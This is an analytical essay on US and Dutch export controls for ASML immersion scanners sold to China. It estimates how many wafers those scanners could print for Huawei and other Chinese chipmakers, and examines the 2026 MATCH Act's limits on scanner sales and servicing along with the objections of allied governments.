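A scanner needs regular maintenance and replacement parts. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) reports that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance, and that a machine maintained this way may last 30 years. The usual estimate that a scanner needs this work about every six months comes from a single expert whom CNAS does not name. AEI gives the same interval but takes it from CNAS.

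ASML's advantage comes partly from information. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an engineer with 30 years in lithography, reports that the scanners produce data that even the factories running them cannot see. ASML uses this data to develop its scanners. The engineer estimates that 350 immersion scanners are operating in China, all dependent on ASML for parts and service. The upgrades suggest that Chinese engineers can do some of the work on the scanners, so CNAS's claim that only ASML can maintain them may be too strong, although a factory that can fit a better component cannot necessarily diagnose every fault.

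ASML does much of the work inside China. Its 2024 annual report highlighted seven repair centres, including one in Beijing that the company was reportedly upgrading in 2025.

US law restricts the servicing of ASML's scanners in China in two ways but doesn't stop it. First, Americans need a licence to service equipment at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML can send engineers of other nationalities. Second, parts under US jurisdiction need a licence if they are going to a restricted company. In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. The House Select Committee found that BIS had approved none of the applications it reviewed. But most of ASML's shipments leave from the Netherlands and generally need no US approval because of the exemption from the foreign direct product rule.

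That leaves most of the decision to the Dutch government. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024, ahead of a visit to the Netherlands by Alan Estevez, the official in charge of US export controls, the Biden administration urged the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China before January 2024. In October 2025 the House committee found that no ally had matched the American restrictions on services to listed companies, although the Netherlands and Japan had introduced some limits based on the customer. Two months later CNAS reported that ASML was still actively servicing machines in China. Dutch policy has therefore allowed at least some servicing to continue, though particular parts or updates may now require licences.

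In 2026 the dispute shifted to a bill in Congress. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after talks in Washington that June.

### How many wafers the scanners could print

AEI has estimated how many advanced chips China could make with the scanners it bought in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year, and a Chinese share of 70 per cent gives about 90. AEI calculates that each can make up to 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one trip of a wafer through the scanner. It concludes that the 90 machines could support several million wafers of 7 nm-class chips.

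Other figures support the number of machines. AEI took the 70 per cent from CNAS, and some accounts present it as China's share of all DUV sales, which would include the simpler dry scanners. The House committee's figures show that it is China's share of immersion scanner sales alone, and that China's share of dry scanner sales was 64 per cent. The CTS estimate of 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 is also consistent with the number, though CTS may have started from the same public data.

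The number of passes is too high, because it assumes that the machines never stop:

275 wafers an hour × 24 hours × 365 days ≈ 2.4 million

Real scanners stop for maintenance and wait for wafers to arrive from other tools. Multi-patterning also slows them down if the factory takes extra measurements to improve overlay. Halving the figure to 1.2 million cautiously allows for these delays.

AEI does not spell out how many passes it assumes for each wafer, and this matters even more. ASML's count of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and AEI's of more than 80 lead to very different answers. If 12 of AEI's 80 layers need four exposures each, the total is 116. That is a pessimistic number for this purpose, since factories print many of the coarser layers on dry scanners. The 90 machines could then process this many wafers a year:

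| Passes per scanner | 34 passes per wafer | 116 passes per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million (no downtime) | 6.4 million wafers | 1.9 million wafers |
| 1.2 million | 3.2 million wafers | 0.9 million wafers |

"Several million" is therefore the optimistic end of the range. Even the lowest figure, however, is far more than Huawei needs for its reported 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. (A die is the piece of silicon cut from the wafer to make one chip, and a large AI processor may combine several.) Suppose that each die is as large as a scanner can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 mm, so that about 60 fit on a wafer. Suppose also that only 20 per cent of them work, which is the low estimate that AEI gives for SMIC's 5 nm process:

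60 dies × 20% = 12 working dies per wafer

1.6 million / 12 ≈ 133,000 wafers

If each scanner makes 1.2 million passes a year, four to 13 scanners could print that many wafers. China has more than 300. Many of those are in factories that make memory or older chips, and a scanner can't be used to make 7 nm chips without the rest of the production line. Still, the margin is so wide that the supply of scanners is very unlikely to determine whether Huawei meets its target.

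China would need far more scanners to match US deployment of AI chips than to meet Huawei's plans for 2026. The House Select Committee cites an estimate that US companies would deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Many were Nvidia processors with two to four times the performance of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, which contains two dies. If each American chip performs only as well as two 910Cs, China would need 56 million working dies to match them. At the same low yield, that would take about 4.7 million wafers and between 130 and 450 scanners. The top of that range exceeds China's entire fleet. A ban on new scanners would therefore have little effect on Huawei's plans for 2026, but it could limit how far China expands afterwards, particularly if yields stay low.

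### Yield, memory and other tools

If SMIC raised its yield from 20 to 40 per cent, it would double its output of working chips without buying another scanner. According to AEI, SMIC's 5 nm process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's. ASML told the House committee that its best immersion scanners could reach 3 to 5 nm only with advanced deposition and etching equipment, and that the yield would probably be too low to make economic sense. ASML has an interest in playing down what its machines can do for China, but the low yield estimates for SMIC are consistent with its claim.

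Multi-patterning adds deposition, etching and measurement steps as well as exposures, so the equipment for those steps is also a constraint. Chinese suppliers are further along in some of these areas than in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware, in 2025 they had more than 40 per cent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, 25 per cent for measurement tools and 18 per cent for lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging.

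Memory may be the tightest limit. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips and placed close to the processor. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose estimates the House Select Committee cites, estimated that Huawei could make 800,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 by using stockpiled HBM, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory remained the bottleneck. Those 300,000 would use 600,000 dies, well short of the 1.6 million that Huawei wants. AEI considers logic chips a harder bottleneck than memory or packaging, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of what the scanners can print. CXMT plans to expand HBM production. If it is a customer for the NXT:1965i, as Moolenaar says, controls on immersion scanners would also affect China's memory supply.

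Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 vary widely. The US government expected no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, and press reports suggested the equivalent of 250,000 910Cs. Even SemiAnalysis's estimate of 800,000 would be less than 6 per cent of the number of AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy in the US, and the American chips perform better. AEI puts China's capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of the US-led chip industry's.

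These numbers are a poor guide to what SMIC itself can make. AEI reports that most of Huawei's 2025 chips used stockpiled TSMC dies. The House committee found that SMIC's advanced capacity had grown only slightly since 2020, although Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC is expanding its Beijing plants for 7 nm and 14 nm chips. As the TSMC stockpile runs out in 2026, Huawei has to rely much more on what SMIC can print with immersion scanners.

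## The 2026 bill to ban sales and servicing across China

In 2026 Chinese factories could still buy some immersion scanners and have most of them serviced. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would end nearly all of those sales and put servicing under US control. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April and in the Senate on 13 April. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add a version to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

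### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) combines a control on all buyers in a country with restrictions on particular companies. The countrywide control covers all immersion scanners, whatever their resolution or overlay, so it would include machines too inaccurate to be covered by the present rules, such as the revived NXT:1965i. Officials would follow a policy of denying licences, which is stricter than a presumption of denial because even applicants with a good reason would be refused. As Khan had proposed, the bill exempts foreign-owned factories already in China. Chinese-owned factories would lose access even if they made only 28 nm chips, so officials would no longer have to work out what a buyer's factory was making.

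The company restrictions go beyond scanners and would bar anything under US jurisdiction from going to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or the Shanghai chipmaker Hua Hong. They also cover other Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips and every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. To prevent evasion through front companies, the bill adds affiliates and any firm with a joint research or technology agreement with one of these companies, which would probably include many firms that aren't fronts.

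Once the bill became law, the Commerce and State Departments would have 150 days to persuade each allied supplier country to adopt equivalent controls. They would then have to tell Congress either that the country had done so, or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security. If diplomacy had failed, Commerce would have to impose American controls on that country's exports. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps.

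### The House version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 on 22 April to approve a narrower text. Sponsors had scaled back the bill after objections from allies and American technology companies, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, but they kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners. The table compares the Senate bill with the committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

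| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Scanner sales to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence needed, with a policy of denial | Licence needed |
| Chipmakers listed | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the ban on immersion scanners as the only countrywide prohibition left after sponsors dropped the one on cryogenic etching tools. That is true only of new prohibitions, because the substitute also covers equipment already on the US control list. The substitute defines scanners by an entry in that list but omits one of the entry's parameters, evidently the overlay limit, so it also covers less accurate machines.

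If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have 150 days under the Senate text, until the end of May 2027, or 240 days under the House text, until late August. Chinese buyers could stockpile scanners in that time. At the rate CTS estimates for 2025, 89 NXT:1980i machines a year, they could buy about 37 more under the Senate deadline or 59 under the House deadline, if the Dutch government licensed the exports.

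The House wording on servicing is somewhat inconsistent. The clauses that impose the controls require only a licence. But officials would also have to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports, and the preceding clause makes that standard a presumption of denial. A strict Commerce Department could use this wording to refuse most repairs.

The House text is also stricter than the Senate's about how allies apply their rules. An ally that adopted matching controls would be exempt from the American ones, but Commerce would have to end the exemption within 60 days if the ally weakened its controls, including through its licensing practices. The Dutch government could not keep an exemption by requiring licences and then approving most applications, as it seems to have done with the NXT:1980i in 2025.

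### The defence bill

In June the substitute's sponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a revised version to the House defence bill for fiscal 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the 240 days, the servicing licence and the five-year limit. It added a duty to consult allies when listing equipment and allowed officials to keep some of their reports to Congress confidential. Filing the amendment did not make it part of the bill.

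In the Senate, supporters planned to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders put forward together. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the package would include the act and two bills on AI chips. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

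A negotiated text has since replaced both drafts. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three bills, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. The compromise gives allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill. Its servicing rule is closer to the House version, in that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The leaders had not released the text by 4 December, so it was not clear whether the five-year limit had survived or which companies the final bill would list. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported that Congress expected to hold the final vote before its year-end recess.

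Much of the recent momentum had little to do with lithography. In November, during a controversy over Nvidia, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### Front companies and lost sales

Supporters argue that restrictions on named companies are too easy to avoid. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, wants countrywide prohibitions because Beijing can use front companies to get around entity-based controls. The three suspected Huawei suppliers that bought equipment freely until December 2024 are good evidence for this. A Chinese company can also install a machine in a factory for older chips that the rules do not directly restrict, as the market research firm TrendForce points out in *USMCA enters annual review*.

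The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replies that European export controls are effective and that "there is no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Companies may be obeying the rules, but the bill's supporters object largely to legal sales, and SMIC made its 7 nm chips with scanners it had bought legally.

FDD Action also argues that American toolmakers lose business because they face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. The sales figures are consistent with this. In 2024 ASML sold almost four times as much to Chinese companies on US lists as the three American equipment makers combined, although part of the gap must be due to the different kinds of machines they sell.

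The argument is weaker for immersion scanners because no American company makes them, so none could gain the sales that ASML lost. American makers of etching and deposition tools might even lose business because, as Khan pointed out, a factory without scanners has no use for their machines.

### The scanners already in China

Even a complete ban on sales would leave China with its existing scanners, which could run for decades with ASML's maintenance. Supporters therefore want the bill to cover servicing too. Both versions of the bill define servicing broadly, to include software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice.

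The lithography engineer who writes as lithos_graphein objects that a servicing ban could hand Chinese toolmakers some 350 machines and the operating data that ASML now collects from them. If ASML had to leave, the factories would need someone else to keep the scanners running, and Chinese toolmakers would be the obvious choice. They could take apart hundreds of working examples of the machine they are trying to build. They could also learn how its parts wear and how its errors develop over years of production, which a company cannot learn from a few prototypes. ASML would lose this information about its scanners in China.

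Supporters could answer, citing CNAS, that the scanners would fail before Chinese engineers learned to maintain them. But Khan thought the scanners could take years to deteriorate, and Chinese engineers have since upgraded some of them on their own.

Chinese factories own their scanners and could let a toolmaker examine one today, but a factory that depends on ASML for repairs has a good reason not to. A servicing ban would remove that reason. The benefit to Chinese toolmakers would have limits, since a company that can replace a worn part cannot necessarily make a lens. The engineer's objection is serious, though nobody can say how many years of development the access would save.

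The size of the fleet is another problem for the ban. Factories could strip some scanners for parts to keep others working. An estimated four to 13 scanners could print enough wafers for Huawei's 2026 target. If 90% of the 350 scanners stopped working, the remaining 35 would still be enough, provided they were in the right factories. A servicing ban would hurt Chinese makers of older chips long before it stopped Huawei, although it could hold back a much larger expansion of AI chip production.

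The December compromise could meet part of the engineer's objection. US officials could refuse ASML permission to service scanners at advanced factories but allow it at factories making older chips, where ASML could then keep its engineers and continue collecting data. Officials might refuse both, however, since BIS had approved none of the ASML applications that the House Select Committee reviewed.

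### China's own immersion scanners

ASML has repeatedly called the bill a bad idea and argues that cutting China off would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagrees. He said in April that "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips" and that he expected this to last for years, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

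Mast's claim is too strong, because Chinese factories already have hundreds of immersion scanners, and domestic ones are coming from Shanghai Aishengna. But a machine in testing or early production is far from ready to replace ASML's, and Chinese suppliers still have only a small share of China's lithography market.

These efforts began when Chinese chipmakers could buy any of ASML's immersion scanners, and SMEE was already planning its own in 2021. China had lost access to EUV scanners in 2019, which gave it a reason to distrust foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers therefore have a motive to develop immersion scanners whatever Congress does, and China's domestic purchasing rule guarantees them some customers.

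A ban would give Chinese toolmakers more customers. By the CTS estimate, Chinese firms paid about €65 million for each NXT:1980i machine, or nearly €6 billion in total in 2025. With ASML gone, much of that money could go to Chinese companies, and factories would have to help make the domestic scanners work. This is the best argument for ASML's claim that a ban would help its rivals. But the toolmakers' main obstacle now is probably building enough good machines, and extra orders cannot solve that quickly. ASML is probably right, but the help would come over years, while Chinese factories would lose access to new ASML scanners within months.

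The bill also tries to slow Chinese toolmakers by cutting them off from parts under US jurisdiction. The Senate text generally controls equipment only if China cannot make it at a comparable quality and in volumes that meet 75 per cent of demand. Quality is comparable if an advanced chipmaker outside China would be just as willing to use the Chinese tool. But the test applies on the date the bill becomes law, and the text lists immersion scanners outright. If Chinese scanners caught up later, the Senate ban would remain, and ASML would lose sales without the ban denying China much. The five-year limit in the House version would at least require Congress to reconsider the ban.

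### The Dutch, European and Japanese positions

The Dutch government's main objection is that the bill is unilateral. Prime Minister Rob Jetten raised that objection and called the bill "extremely unwise". On 25 November his foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet. Dutch members of parliament support the government, and some want European measures to protect ASML, 快科技 reported.

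At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, and several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," Šefčovič said afterwards, according to Xinhua. He offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. Germany has its own commercial interest, because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German.

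The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path" and calls for officials to consider positive incentives for allies. But an ally would still have to adopt the American policy or have the United States impose it. The 150-day deadline is also short. The Dutch controls of September 2023 came into force about seven months after the understanding with Washington, and the Dutch extension of 2024 followed the American rule by more than ten months, so neither would have met it. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that Chinese buyers used those months to stockpile.

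The White House told the Europeans only that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited by 葉.

Japan would also have to tighten its rules. It controls scanners only up to an overlay of 2.4 nm and has no presumption of denial. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon, Canon and ASML as the bill's main targets, although Canon, unlike the other two, does not make immersion scanners. Tokyo Electron, which sells other chipmaking equipment, probably has more to lose. TrendForce reports that Japan's equipment association expects sales to grow by 26 per cent in fiscal 2026 and another 13 per cent the year after, largely because of demand for AI chips and memory, so the industry can absorb some losses. The European objections in November were about sovereignty as much as sales, and the sovereignty argument applies equally to Japan.

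### American leverage and Chinese retaliation

The United States could enforce the bill without its allies' consent. Under both versions, a foreign machine would be subject to US controls if it has any controlled American content, or contains a chip presumably made with American technology. Low US content protected a sale when Commerce examined the EUV scanner, but it would no longer do so. Commerce could already do much of this by removing the Netherlands and Japan from the list of exempt countries, so the bill's main legal effect would be to require officials to use a power they have chosen not to use.

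Commerce could also restrict components instead of whole scanners. The House text calls for officials to consider controls on deep-ultraviolet light sources, lasers and optics. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, and Commerce could forbid their use in any scanner bound for China. Light sources need replacement parts, so the restriction would also affect scanners already in China. But Japan's Gigaphoton makes competing light sources, so the restriction would be much more effective if Japan cooperated. Over time, European firms might redesign their machines to avoid American parts, as companies warned when BIS issued its first rules in 2022.

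China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. JPMorgan expects the controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉. This loss is half of China's present share, presumably because ASML could still sell its simpler dry scanners there and sell some of the restricted machines elsewhere. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous" for ASML. That is hard to reconcile with JPMorgan's figure, though the bank's estimate excludes the cost of stronger Chinese competitors later.

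Chinese retaliation is also hard to account for in a revenue forecast. In July, Beijing called the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's State Council had already issued regulations on 7 April, five days after the MATCH Act reached the House, allowing countermeasures against foreign laws that unlawfully apply beyond their own borders. Beijing could also restrict raw materials, as it did with gallium and germanium in 2023. ASML would be especially exposed because it has staff and a repair centre in China, and obeying an American order to stop servicing scanners could bring it into conflict with the Chinese authorities.
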